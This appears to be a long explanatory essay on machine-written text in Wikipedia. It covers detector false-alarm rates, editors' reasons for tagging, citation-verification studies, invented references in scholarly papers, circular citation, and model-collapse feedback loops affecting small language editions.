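Even a good detector gives poor results if there is little machine-written text to find. Let *p* be the share of drafts that are machine-written, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human drafts that it wrongly flags. Then:

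share of flags that are right = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Assume a detector that catches 90% of machine-written drafts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones, and give it 1,000 drafts:

| | 15% machine-written | 1% machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written drafts flagged | 135 of 150 | 9 of 10 |
| Human drafts flagged | 17 of 850 | about 20 of 990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 89% | 31% |

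Such a detector is a reasonable way to decide which new drafts to check first, but scanning the whole encyclopedia with it would be a mistake. If 1% of the English edition's 7 million articles were machine-written, the detector would correctly flag 63,000 articles and wrongly flag almost 139,000.

Cutting false alarms matters far more here than catching the last few machine-written pages. If the false alarm rate were 0.1% instead of 2%, 90% of the flags on old articles would be correct. Editors can also use page histories to scan only text added since ChatGPT's release, starting with additions from accounts that have already caused trouble.

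### What editors give as their reasons

When editors on the English edition suspect an article is machine-written, they can tag it with a warning banner and add a reason. Morgenstern and colleagues collected all 11,882 of these tags from October 2024 to September 2026. A reason was given for 6,046 of them, nearly all from December 2025 or later. The researchers sorted the reasons by hand into 467 labels and compared them with 74 survey responses from school and university students in Vermont.

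The two groups often disagreed about what AI writing is like. Students thought it was too neutral and lacked opinions, whereas editors thought it was too enthusiastic and promotional. Morgenstern and colleagues conclude that people tend to suspect that a machine wrote a text when it doesn't suit its setting. If so, a newcomer who hasn't yet learned Wikipedia's flat tone is at particular risk of being mistaken for a chatbot.

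Some of the reasons editors gave are alarming. They cited grammatical errors, but also "suspiciously sophisticated" writing. One cited the word "whilst", which is ordinary British English, and another simply noted that the user was a newcomer.

The reasons also changed quickly. In December 2025 roughly 80% of them referred to a feature of the text. By September 2026 under 20% did, and over 80% referred to something outside the article, most often the noticeboard where editors discuss suspected AI use. This could be an improvement, since a noticeboard case may document someone's behaviour over dozens of edits, which is better evidence than a suspicious choice of words. But 1,475 of the reasons were only a link to the noticeboard, so a contributor who disagrees has no specific sentence to defend.

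Three of the 797 editors who placed tags accounted for about 70% of them, so a few people's habits have a large effect. When the researchers left those three out, the shift toward the noticeboard still appeared, but about two months later. The researchers did not check whether the tags were correct, so the study can't show how many people the editors wrongly accused.

### Who gets wrongly accused

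Second-language writers probably face the highest risk of being wrongly flagged, which an average error rate for the whole site would not show. Morgenstern and colleagues cite a 2023 test of 14 detectors, which correctly identified about 96% of human-written texts but only 76% of those that had been machine-translated into English. Current detectors may do better, but if the false alarm rate in the calculation above were 24% instead of 2%, only about 40% of flags would be right, even if 15% of the drafts were machine-written.

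An experienced editor accused of using a chatbot can point to years of work, some of it older than ChatGPT. A newcomer has only the disputed text, and nothing in it can prove who wrote it. Las Vergnas imagines two researchers who end up with the same wording, one by accepting a chatbot's argument without thinking and the other by working it out in a long, critical exchange with the chatbot. No detector could tell the two apart, because their texts are identical. An edition that is short of recruits will be harmed if it drives many newcomers away over accusations that neither side can settle.

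Asking an editor about the content is fairer than asking "Did you use AI?", since people who used it may lie and people who didn't may be offended. A question like "Which page of this book gives her birth year as 1817?" has an answer that anyone with the book can check. Some instructors in Wiki Education's programme already respond to a flag by talking with the student. In some cases they found that the machine-written text had been in the Wikipedia article before the student edited it.

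### What the cleanup costs

Nobody seems to have timed this work on a large scale, so any estimate depends on assumptions. Suppose a chatbot writes a four-paragraph draft with 20 citations in one minute. If a reviewer needs six minutes to open each source and look for the claim, checking the draft takes two hours, or 120 times as long as writing it. Books and paywalled journals would take longer.

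A reviewer who rejects the draft at the first false citation can stop much sooner. If three citations in ten are bad, finding one takes about three or four checks, or 20 minutes. This brings the ratio down to 20 to 1, but only for bad drafts, because a reviewer has to check all 20 citations to clear a sound one.

False alarms therefore take up a disproportionate share of the work. In the earlier example with 15% machine-written drafts, the 135 correct flags would take 45 hours at 20 minutes each. The 17 wrongly flagged human drafts, if their citations are sound, would take another 34 hours, which is 43% of the work for 11% of the flags.

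Machine-written text also enters the knowledge commons through the sources that human editors cite. The French news outlet Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. LaLIST's *Billet : Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them. At six minutes each, checking these references would take more than 3,000 hours. Editors can save some of that time by judging each site once instead of checking every reference, but they would still have to find a better source for each claim or remove the claim.

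## Checking that citations support the claims

A reviewer might spend six minutes checking one citation in five steps, and the citation can fail at any of them. Suppose the article about the chemist contains the sentence "Born in 1871, she studied in Zurich and patented a blue dye", followed by one footnote citing a biography.

1. *Isolate one claim.* The sentence makes three claims, and the footnote may cover only the dye. The reviewer may also need earlier sentences to know who "she" is. Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI*, looked at 30 cited sentences and found that about a third depended on a reference of this kind.
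2. *Open the source.* A chatbot may have invented it. A real page may also have vanished or sit behind a paywall, which is no evidence against the claim. Archived copies help, but a commenter in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Identify cases where reference does not support published claim* warns that websites have started to block the Internet Archive.
3. *Find the passage.* The support may be scattered. Where a claim rested on several sentences of a source, those sentences were 8.7 sentences apart on average, as Walden, Ricci and colleagues found in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025).
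4. *Decide whether the passage supports the claim.* If nothing in the source does, the citation fails verification. PolitiFact found an example in Grokipedia, a machine-written encyclopedia, which mentioned the death of the singer Feist's father and cited a 2017 ranking of Canadian indie rock songs. The ranking doesn't mention his death, and he was still alive that year.
5. *Judge the source.* The biography may give 1871 and still be worthless as evidence, because a chatbot wrote it or because its author took the year from Wikipedia.

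A program can easily test whether a source exists. The other steps require reading, and most of the faults reviewers have found in machine-written articles show up only in those steps.

### What Wiki Education found in 178 articles

Wiki Education ran all 3,078 new articles that its programmes had produced since 2022 through the AI-text detector Pangram, which flagged 178. About half of its staff then spent a month in summer 2025 checking the flagged articles against their sources. Wiki Education published the results in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* in January 2026.

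Only 7% of the flagged articles cited invented sources, the problem the staff had expected. More than two thirds failed verification, meaning that they contained plausible sentences with citations to real, relevant-looking sources, but the information was not in those sources. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed.

At least 119 articles failed verification, and about 12 of those had invented sources. A tool that only checks whether sources exist would have caught the 12 but missed at least 107 others, about nine in ten of the faulty articles.

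That tool would also miss some invented sources if it checked only whether links work. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o invented 35 of the 176 references it supplied on mental health. The model gave 33 of the invented references a DOI, the permanent identifier of a scholarly article, and 21 of those DOIs led to real articles on unrelated subjects. The tool therefore has to compare the cited title and authors with those of the linked article.

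The staff spent far longer cleaning up than the students had probably spent writing. When the staff proposed several wholly made-up articles for deletion, other editors removed the proposals.

### Whether people cite any better

Wiki Education did not check an equal sample of human-written articles. In a Hacker News thread about the review (2026), a commenter objected that failed verification had always been rampant on Wikipedia and asked how often human-written articles failed the same check. The missing comparison is the review's most important gap, though other research partly fills it.

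Walden and colleagues split the sentences of 1,485 English Wikipedia biographies into single claims and had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, compare about 100,000 of these claims with their cited sources. The model found no support for 26.5% of them. Some of these claims probably had support in a book or paywalled article that the model couldn't open, or in a source that the article cites one sentence later. The judgments are also uncertain. When pairs of researchers rated 160 claims by hand, their agreement was only 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

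Many of the biographies gave the dates and places of birth and death only in the introduction, although the introduction is supposed to summarise the rest of the article and often has no footnotes. Of all claims in introductions, 82% could not be traced through the body of the article to a cited source.

Human experts found a similar figure for a very different subject. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) compared Wikipedia's articles on human genes with articles by WikiCrow, a program that searches scientific papers and writes from what it finds. Biologists who didn't know which text each statement came from judged that 29% of Wikipedia's cited statements lacked support, compared with 14% of WikiCrow's.

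Scholars may be no more careful. *Bibliometric Analysis and a Call for Increased Rigor in Citing Scientific Literature* quotes a 25% error rate for citations in medical journals, with half of the errors major.

These rates are per claim, while Wiki Education's "two thirds" is per article. If 26.5% of claims fail independently of one another, an article with ten cited claims has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure. So if one bad sentence was enough for an article to fail, two thirds would be a good result by comparison. The finding that nearly every cited sentence failed in most of the flagged articles is much stronger evidence, because no human baseline is close to that failure rate.

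Another commenter on Hacker News, chrisjj, suggested that many more articles might be machine-written and that Pangram had detected only the bad ones. Pangram scores the prose, not the footnotes, so it cannot directly detect unsupported claims. But a student who checked each source and rewrote the chatbot's text would probably avoid both detection and unsupported claims. The result therefore probably applies mainly to chatbot text that people pasted in with few changes.

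Wiki Education could answer most of these doubts by checking a sample of the other 2,900 articles. It would need to draw the sample from the same terms as the flagged articles, mix the two groups, and have reviewers check them without knowing which had been flagged.

The WikiCrow result suggests that machine-written text need not fail so often. One reason to discount it is that FutureHouse, the nonprofit that built WikiCrow, also designed the test. Another is that graders could accept a statement as supported if any biology undergraduate would know it, which is looser than Wikipedia's own rule, as Bayer (2024) points out in *Article-writing AI is less "prone to reasoning errors (or hallucinations)"*. That leniency applied to both sides, however. The gap between WikiCrow and the students' chatbots more likely comes from the order of work. WikiCrow found passages first and then wrote from them,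 and each article cost about $4.48. A chatbot without a search tool writes the sentence first and then supplies a reference that looks suitable.

### Newer models and the July 2026 follow-up

Students produced the flagged articles between late 2022 and the first half of 2025, so the review describes the chatbots of those years. Invented references became less common over that period. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* found that 51% of 732 references in six early studies, mostly of GPT-3.5, were invented, compared with 20% for GPT-4o. The studies covered different subjects, and the subject affects the rate a lot. GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28% on binge eating disorder. By November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past".

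Citations to real sources that don't support the claim seem harder to eliminate. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 test by Wu and colleagues in which about 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support in the cited source, even when the model could search the web. It also describes a 2026 experiment by van Dort and Heuss on a model that looks up documents, which found that the model's decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (September 2026) reported that even the most advanced models frequently cite the wrong medical papers. Nobody seems to have repeated Wiki Education's article-by-article check on text from the models of late 2026, so the failure rate it found may be much too high or too low for them.

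Wiki Education reported in its July 2026 follow-up that the flagged share of students' contributions had been falling since mid-2025 and was just above 10%. The follow-up does not include a new failure rate. In autumn 2025, 5% of Wiki Education's participants triggered an alert on a live article, compared with the 25% it had expected from the earlier trend.

The more useful part of the follow-up is that the student who added the text now has to check it. When Pangram flags text in a live article, staff remove it and ask the student to confirm every claim by quoting the paragraph of the source that supports it. A student who did read the sources can do this quickly. Text that passes can go back into the article, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Wiki Education is also introducing an exercise in which students try to verify text that Pangram flagged in a past participant's work. The organization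 admits that it has no good way of knowing how much AI-written text Pangram misses.

### What software can check

Petroni and colleagues at Meta and elsewhere built an early citation checker, SIDE, and published it in 2023 after releasing a preprint. SIDE splits a cited web page into passages, scores how well each one supports the claim, and keeps the best score. It then searches 134 million web pages for a source that scores higher.

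The developers tested SIDE on citations that editors had tagged as failing verification, mixed with citations from Wikipedia's best articles. With a threshold that caught only 15% of the tagged citations, about 90% of SIDE's flags were right. The test was fairly easy, because many of the tagged citations led to pages like a newspaper's home page, and counting the parts of the web address was a surprisingly good way to spot them.

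A further check showed how often people make mistakes at the third step. The developers read the full sources for 136 citations where paid annotators had found no evidence in a selected passage. They confirmed the annotators' verdict for 41%. For 30%, the source fully supported the claim in text that the annotators had overlooked or never saw. When 43 Wikipedia users compared sources for claims that SIDE had flagged as doubtful, they chose SIDE's suggestion 26% of the time and the existing citation 16% of the time. Scientific American gives 21% and 10% for the published version.

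Editors now have simpler tools based on general language models. One is Alaexis's *AI Source Verification*, a script that a Wikipedia editor updated in March 2026. When a user clicks a footnote, a model reads the source, judges whether it supports the claim, and explains why. Alaexis reports that the script detects about 70% of bad citations and wrongly flags fewer than 15% of good ones. Alaexis also reports that roughly one reference in 20 to 50 has a genuine problem.

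That last figure is about a tenth of Walden and colleagues' 26.5%. Much of the gap must come from what each counts. Alaexis counts accuracy problems that a person has confirmed, whereas Walden and colleagues count every part of a sentence that the accessible source doesn't support. Anyone who quotes a rate of failed verification should say which they mean.

Like a detector, the script can produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. If 3% of 1,000 ordinary citations are bad, it will catch 21 of the 30 but may wrongly flag up to 145 good ones, so only about one flag in eight would be right. In a machine-written article where 70% of the citations are bad, over 90% of its flags would be right. It therefore makes sense to use a detector such as Pangram to pick out machine-written articles, and then a citation checker to find the faulty sentences in them.

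*Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (Sáez Trumper, 2026) describes a model the Wikimedia Foundation has deployed to predict which sentences need a reference. In September 2025, over 550,000 English Wikipedia articles had a "citation needed" tag. The model doesn't assess the quality of existing references. The Foundation's task for that remains open on Wikimedia Phabricator, where contributors have identified two persistent problems. A program can wrongly classify a blocked or paywalled page as a source that lacks the claim, and existing tools cannot handle a sentence whose parts rely on different references.

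### Contradictions within Wikipedia

A reviewer can sometimes find an error without opening any source, by noticing that two articles contradict each other. If a list of chemists and a chemist's biography give different years for the same event, such as 1817 and 1871, at least one is wrong.

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLAIRE, a program that takes one fact, searches the rest of English Wikipedia for conflicting information, and scores how likely a contradiction is. In one case, an article correctly said that François de Bourbon-Montpensier became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, while a table elsewhere gave the date as 1492, the year of his birth.

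Researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of them as real contradictions, or 3.3% of the sample (±1.7 percentage points). The true rate may be higher because CLAIRE misses some contradictions. In a larger collection of contradictions from important articles, over half were numerical, and 42% of those were off by exactly one, often in a year.

Half of CLAIRE's flags in the random sample were false alarms, so a person needs to check them. On a harder test, CLAIRE scored a contradicted fact higher than a consistent one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight experienced editors found 65% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE than with their usual tools. The researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several contradictions, so the gain on an ordinary article would probably be smaller.

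Contradictions also get into the answer keys that developers use to grade models. Semnani and colleagues found that 4.0% of the examples in AmbigQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, conflict with something else in the encyclopedia. They found the same problem in 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported in FEVEROUS, a fact-checking test.

### Invented references in scholarly papers

Wikipedia's rules favour scholarly sources, so an editor who follows them relies on scholars having checked their own references. Maxim Topaz, a researcher at Columbia University, started counting invented references after an AI tool inserted one into a commentary he was writing. He had checked the references himself, but a journal editor caught the invented one, he told 林姿辰 of the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily*.

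An audit in *The Lancet* covered 2.47 million biomedical papers. It found that 2,810 of them contained a total of 4,046 invented references, out of 97.1 million references overall, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers.

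Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method on 111 million references. They measured the share of titles they could not match to any known work, subtracted the share from before ChatGPT, and treated the excess as invented. They estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025 in four collections of papers. In a sample of biology preprints, journals left 85% of the invented references in the published versions.

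The two audits give very different rates of invented references in biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate 27 per 10,000 references for August 2025, while Topaz's figures work out at about 1.4 per 10,000 for early 2026. Topaz's team counted only references it had individually classified as fabricated, so it probably missed some. The excess that Zhao and colleagues measured may include real works whose titles a chatbot garbled. The rise in invented references is therefore much better established than their rate, and smaller counts also show it. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-technology conferences over two years, half of them at the most recent meeting. *Testing Our Foundations* (Arnold, Camp and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 3 invented references in a computing education conference's 2025 proceedings and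 17 in its 2026 proceedings.

Topaz cautions that his audit does not establish the cause. Paper mills, which sell fake research papers, have added to the problem, as have weak journal checks. La Nación's *Un estudio detectó autores "fantasmas" de IA en publicaciones académicas* (2026) reports on a preprint that found 1,655 records crediting academic works to apparently fictitious people.

In Topaz's audit, review articles had 57% more invented references per paper than other articles. This is bad for Wikipedia because its medical editors prefer reviews to single studies. Reviews also cite fake research. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* found that 17 of 299 systematic reviews cited three or more paper-mill articles, and a US federal rule on compensable illnesses cited one of the worst affected reviews. A Wikipedia sentence based on such a review would pass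 the first four steps of the check, and an editor would have to open the review's own references to find the fault.

### When the source copied Wikipedia

In July 2008 Dylan Breves, an American student, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that the animal was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up. Eric Randall reported in *The New Yorker* in 2014 that the name had since appeared in the *Independent*, the *Daily Mail* and a book from a university press. It was also still in the Wikipedia article, which by then cited a 2010 *Telegraph* piece as evidence.

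In circular citation, an article cites a source that copied the claim from the article itself. An ordinary check misses this because the source exists, is respectable and contains the claim. The best way to catch it is to compare dates. The article's public history shows when the claim first appeared, and a source published before then cannot have copied it from the article. A later source may still be independent, but the reviewer has to find out where its author got the fact. If an article about a chemist has given the date 1871 since 2009, an obituary published when she died is better evidence for that date than any number of websites from 2015, which may have copied the article.

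Scholars made the same kind of error long before Wikipedia. El Louadi recounts how medical authors cited a "Dr. O. Uplavici" for 50 years. In 1887 Jaroslav Hlava published an article in Czech titled *O úplavici* ("On Dysentery"). A German journal summarised it without naming him, later writers took the title for the author's name, and nobody corrected the error until 1938. Modern audits can miss similar errors. Zhao and colleagues accept a title as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite it, so an invented title will pass if enough authors have copied it from one another.

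## Keeping machine-written errors from returning through training

Dylan Breves's invented name for the coati got back into Wikipedia because journalists had copied it from there. Language models can also bring errors back. Suppose a model learns from Wikipedia that a chemist was born in 1871, which is wrong, and a blogger publishes a short biography that the model wrote. An editor checking the date may find the blog and leave the error in place, and the next model then learns it from both pages.

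Recursive contamination, the return of machine-written text into the material from which later models learn or answer, causes two problems that people often confuse:

- In the *statistical loop*, models train on the output of earlier models and gradually lose rare cases. No sentence has to be false. The chemist disappears because each model writes about her less often than its training text did.
- In the *factual loop*, a particular false claim enters a reference work, models learn it, and people take the models' answers as confirmation. The chemist stays in the record with the wrong year.

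Keeping all the old human-written text protects rare cases, but if that text gives 1871, it protects the error as well.

### Why rare cases disappear first

A bell curve is enough to show the statistical loop. It has a centre and a variance, which is the average squared distance from the centre. Draw *n* numbers from the curve, fit a new curve to them, draw *n* numbers from the new curve, and keep going. The fitted centre is the sample's own average, and the numbers lie a little closer to that than to the true centre. The fitted variance is therefore slightly too small on average:

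expected variance after *t* rounds = (1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ × original variance

If each round uses 100 numbers, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. With a million numbers per round, the same loss takes a million rounds.

The loss is greatest among numbers far from the centre. About one in 22 of the original numbers was more than two standard deviations out. A curve with the same centre and 37% of the variance produces a number that far out about once in 1,000 draws. A typical run loses even more variance than the average suggests. The median run keeps only about 13%, because a few runs that keep most of their variance pull the average up.

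Statisticians often divide by *n* − 1 instead of *n* when they estimate a variance, which keeps the average from shrinking but doesn't prevent the collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) proves that the variance still falls to zero with probability 1. The average holds steady only because a dwindling share of runs has a very large variance.

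Facts can vanish more abruptly, since a sample either contains a fact or doesn't. If a sample of text mentions the chemist once on average, there is a 37% chance that it doesn't mention her. The next model then can't learn about her, and neither can later ones unless somebody adds fresh text. For a fact that appears ten times on average, the chance that the sample omits it is about 1 in 22,000.

### From bell curves to language models

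Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early model collapse, in which a model loses information about rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data. To look for both in language models, they further trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles. The trained model then generated a replacement for the whole set, 64 tokens at a time, and they trained the next model on it.

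They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the test text better. Training on the real articles cut it from 115 to 34. When later generations trained on none of the original text, performance dropped "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28 or that it rose by 20 to 28 points. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, described the results in an earlier version of the paper as a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the first model, which fits only the first reading. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance dropped only slightly.

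More of the output became the kind of text the first model found highly predictable, while some was text the first model would never have produced. Given a prompt about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled passage on church architecture. By the fifth generation, the text was about something that "had been translated into more than 100" languages.

Developers do not normally throw away their old data, however. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if they keep it. They studied linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, and had each round's model generate the data for the next. Let *C* be the error after the first round, when the model has seen only real data. Then:

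error after *t* rounds, replacing old data = *C* × *t*

error after *t* rounds, keeping all data = *C* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*t*²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because the data from round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the pile when they are added. Their noise therefore has 1/*i* of its usual effect on the model, and the squared error it causes is divided by *i*². Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered an intermediate case, in which the developer discards the old data but generates a larger set each round, as big as the whole pile would have been.

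| Rounds | Replace old data | Replace with ever larger sets | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

(Error as a multiple of *C*.)

Experiments with small language models gave similar results. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Test error rose when each round's generated stories replaced the previous data, and stayed level or fell when they were added to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data were machine-written. The experiment can still test for drift, but children's stories contain few rare facts that a model could lose.

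Their experiment with pictures of faces had less comforting results. Error rose slowly even when they kept all the data, and the model stopped producing glasses and accessories while still varying the more obvious features.

### What the two sides disagree about

Part of the dispute is about what "collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. For example, two groups disagreed about a chart in which an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because error rose at all, while the other thought collapse had been avoided because error stopped rising.

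Whether the regression result counts as collapse also depends on the definition. If people had supplied all the data, ten rounds' worth would have cut the error to a tenth of *C*. With ten rounds of mostly machine-made data, the error is 1.55 *C*, about 15 times as high, so nine tenths of the data have done nothing to improve the model. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result is a collapse even though the error stays bounded.

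Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a version of the bell-curve problem that is closer to the real web. Each round adds new real and generated numbers to the pile, and nobody can tell which are which. They proved that the fitted curve still converges to the true one as long as the real share of each new batch stays above some fixed minimum, however small. The curve converges even if the real share falls toward zero, provided it falls slowly.

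Convergence can be very slow, though. If less than half of each batch is generated, doubling the amount of data roughly halves the squared error of the estimated centre. If 90% is generated, Turgeman and Tirer's equations imply that halving it takes about 32 times as much data. They conclude that detecting and removing generated data is still worthwhile, even though collapse is avoidable in theory without it. A bell curve also has only a centre and a spread to learn, so their proof gives little assurance about rare facts, such as one that appears on three web pages.

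Other work from 2026 still differs widely on the risk of collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises earlier results as showing that stability depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data kept and the growth of the training set.

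Critics of the predictions of catastrophic model collapse have the stronger argument. Such a collapse would require developers to delete their human-written data, which they have no reason to do, and models have kept improving while machine-written text has spread across the web. But Schaeffer and colleagues, who are among these critics, call the threat to rare cases very real, and rare cases make up most of an encyclopedia.

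### Checking synthetic data, and what the checker doesn't know

Developers rarely train on model output without first filtering it with a program, a stronger model or human raters. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) tested this kind of filtering on arithmetic problems. A model trained on 10 million unfiltered synthetic examples did worse than the model that generated them, which had trained on one-fiftieth as many. With filtering, the new model could do better than its generator, even if the filter was not very good. On a scale where 0.5 means choosing examples at random and 1 means choosing perfectly, the new model overtook its generator when the filter scored about 0.6.

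*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained on checked synthetic data sometimes outperformed models trained on the full human-written dataset. This helps explain why training on synthetic data works well in practice, although early theory predicted poor results.

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output, keeping only what a checker accepted. The digits became about as clear as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. But their mathematical analysis, again of linear regression, shows that such a process converges on whatever the checker treats as true. A stricter checker changes how fast the process converges but not what it converges on, so unless the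 checker is free of bias, the early gains level off and may reverse.

A developer might use Wikipedia as the checker, keeping a synthetic biography only if its facts match the encyclopedia. As long as the chemist's article wrongly gives 1871, the filter will keep biographies that repeat the error and reject those that give the right year. This would speed up the factual loop. It also wouldn't stop the statistical loop, because the filter can remove false biographies but can't add human-written ones.

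### When false claims multiply and when they level off

A small model shows what the factual loop depends on. Let *E* be the number of false claims in a reference work, and assume that in each round of, say, three months:

- machine-written text adds *N* claims, of which a share *a* are newly false because a model invented or mistranslated something;
- each false claim already in the work leads to *m* further copies, in other articles or language editions, because models have learned it or looked it up;
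- editors review a share *r* of the new text and catch a share *c* of the errors in what they review, so a new error survives with probability *s* = 1 − *rc*;
- editors correct a share *k* of the old errors.

Then:

*E* next round = (1 − *k*)*E* + *s*(*aN* + *mE*)

If *sm* is smaller than *k*, editors correct old errors faster than surviving copies appear, and the number of errors settles at *saN* ÷ (*k* − *sm*). Otherwise the number keeps growing, at least until copies make up a large part of the new text and the model no longer applies.

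The figures below are invented because nobody has measured *m*. They assume 10,000 new claims per round, 5% of them newly false, one new copy for every five existing errors, reviewers who catch 80% of the errors they look at, and a 10% chance per round that somebody corrects an old error. The work starts with no errors.

| Share of new text reviewed | Errors after 10 rounds | Errors after 50 rounds | In the long run |
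|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,150 | 2,850 | settle at about 3,200 |
| 75% | 1,830 | 6,360 | settle at 10,000 |
| 50% | 3,290 | 25,400 | keep growing |

The tipping point is a review rate of 62.5%. A community could remain below it for years without noticing, because after ten rounds the best and worst cases differ by less than a factor of three.

When an edition adds more claims, there are more to check and volunteers can check a smaller share of them. If they can check 7,500 claims per round, they cover 75% of 10,000 new claims but only 50% of 15,000. A translation tool that raises output by half can therefore push an edition from stable to unstable even if the translations are no worse than before. This is the best argument for a limit like the one Korean editors put on WikiVault.

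The model's assumption that reviewers catch a fixed share of errors is too optimistic. A false year on one page looks doubtful when three other pages give a different one. Once AI models have spread the false year to a dozen sites, a reviewer who searches for it finds many pages that give the same year. If the catch rate for copied errors falls from 80% to 60% as a result, errors start to increase in the edition where reviewers check 75% of new text.

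Old errors may also last longer than the table assumes. *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025) cites research that found over half of Wikipedia articles never improved in quality. On such pages *k* is close to zero, so even a modest rate of copying will exceed it. Tarkowski and Valdelli add that AI is weakening journalism and academic publishing most in poorer countries, where both were already short of money. With fewer independent sources there, copied errors will be harder to catch.

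### The editions with nobody to check

Small language editions of Wikipedia come close to the worst case in this model. The clearest example is Greenlandic Wikipedia, which a Wikimedia committee agreed to close in September 2025. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* gives the reasons. Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and most articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental translation programs, and later tools such as Google Translate, had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. The edition's only active administrator, who had academic expertise in Greenlandic, had to find and delete it.

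Here the error is in the language itself as well as the facts. Translation systems learn from text in each language, and a small Wikipedia may be one of the largest collections of such text online. The next system then learns to translate badly from the bad translations in the encyclopedia. A learner of Greenlandic, or a developer who doesn't read it, probably can't spot a garbled sentence the way an English speaker can in English.

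Greenlandic is an extreme case, but it doesn't seem to be isolated. Volunteers on four African-language editions told *MIT Technology Review* in 2025 that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The volunteers know these editions well, but their figures are estimates, and a proper count would need fluent readers to check a random sample. Even if the true share were half as high, a model that learned those languages from Wikipedia would learn a good part of them from the output of older translation software.

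Programs were mass-producing Wikipedia articles long before ChatGPT. Reeves and Simperl recount that Wikipedia's first bot wrote articles from US census results. Programs generated over half the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and one user generated more than a million articles of disputed quality in Egyptian Arabic.

A census bot's mistakes are easier to correct than a language model's. The bot copies a number from a table into a fixed sentence, so its mistakes follow a pattern, and whoever finds one can rerun the program to correct every affected page, whereas a model's mistranslations differ from page to page. But the bots' articles are still a problem in the statistical loop, because a language model that reads hundreds of thousands of near-identical sentences about villages learns a very narrow version of the language.

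### Closing, capping, paying or leaving out

Closing an edition stops the supply of bad text and removes a site that looks more authoritative than it is. It can't remove the copies already in training sets, and it leaves speakers without an encyclopedia in their language. The decision to close Greenlandic Wikipedia softened that loss by moving any remaining content to the Incubator, where new editions develop before they become independent. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) describes an edition that moved from the Incubator to independence. Nawat is an Indigenous language of El Salvador, and a collective of native speakers, elders and learners spent several years running workshops to coin new words, translate the site's interface and train contributors before the edition became official. Greenlandic Wikipedia never had such a group, and software could not have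 done the group's work.

A limit on translations suits an edition that has some fluent editors but not enough. It takes little effort, and editors can raise it as they catch up. But it works only if someone enforces it, and it doesn't reduce the backlog.

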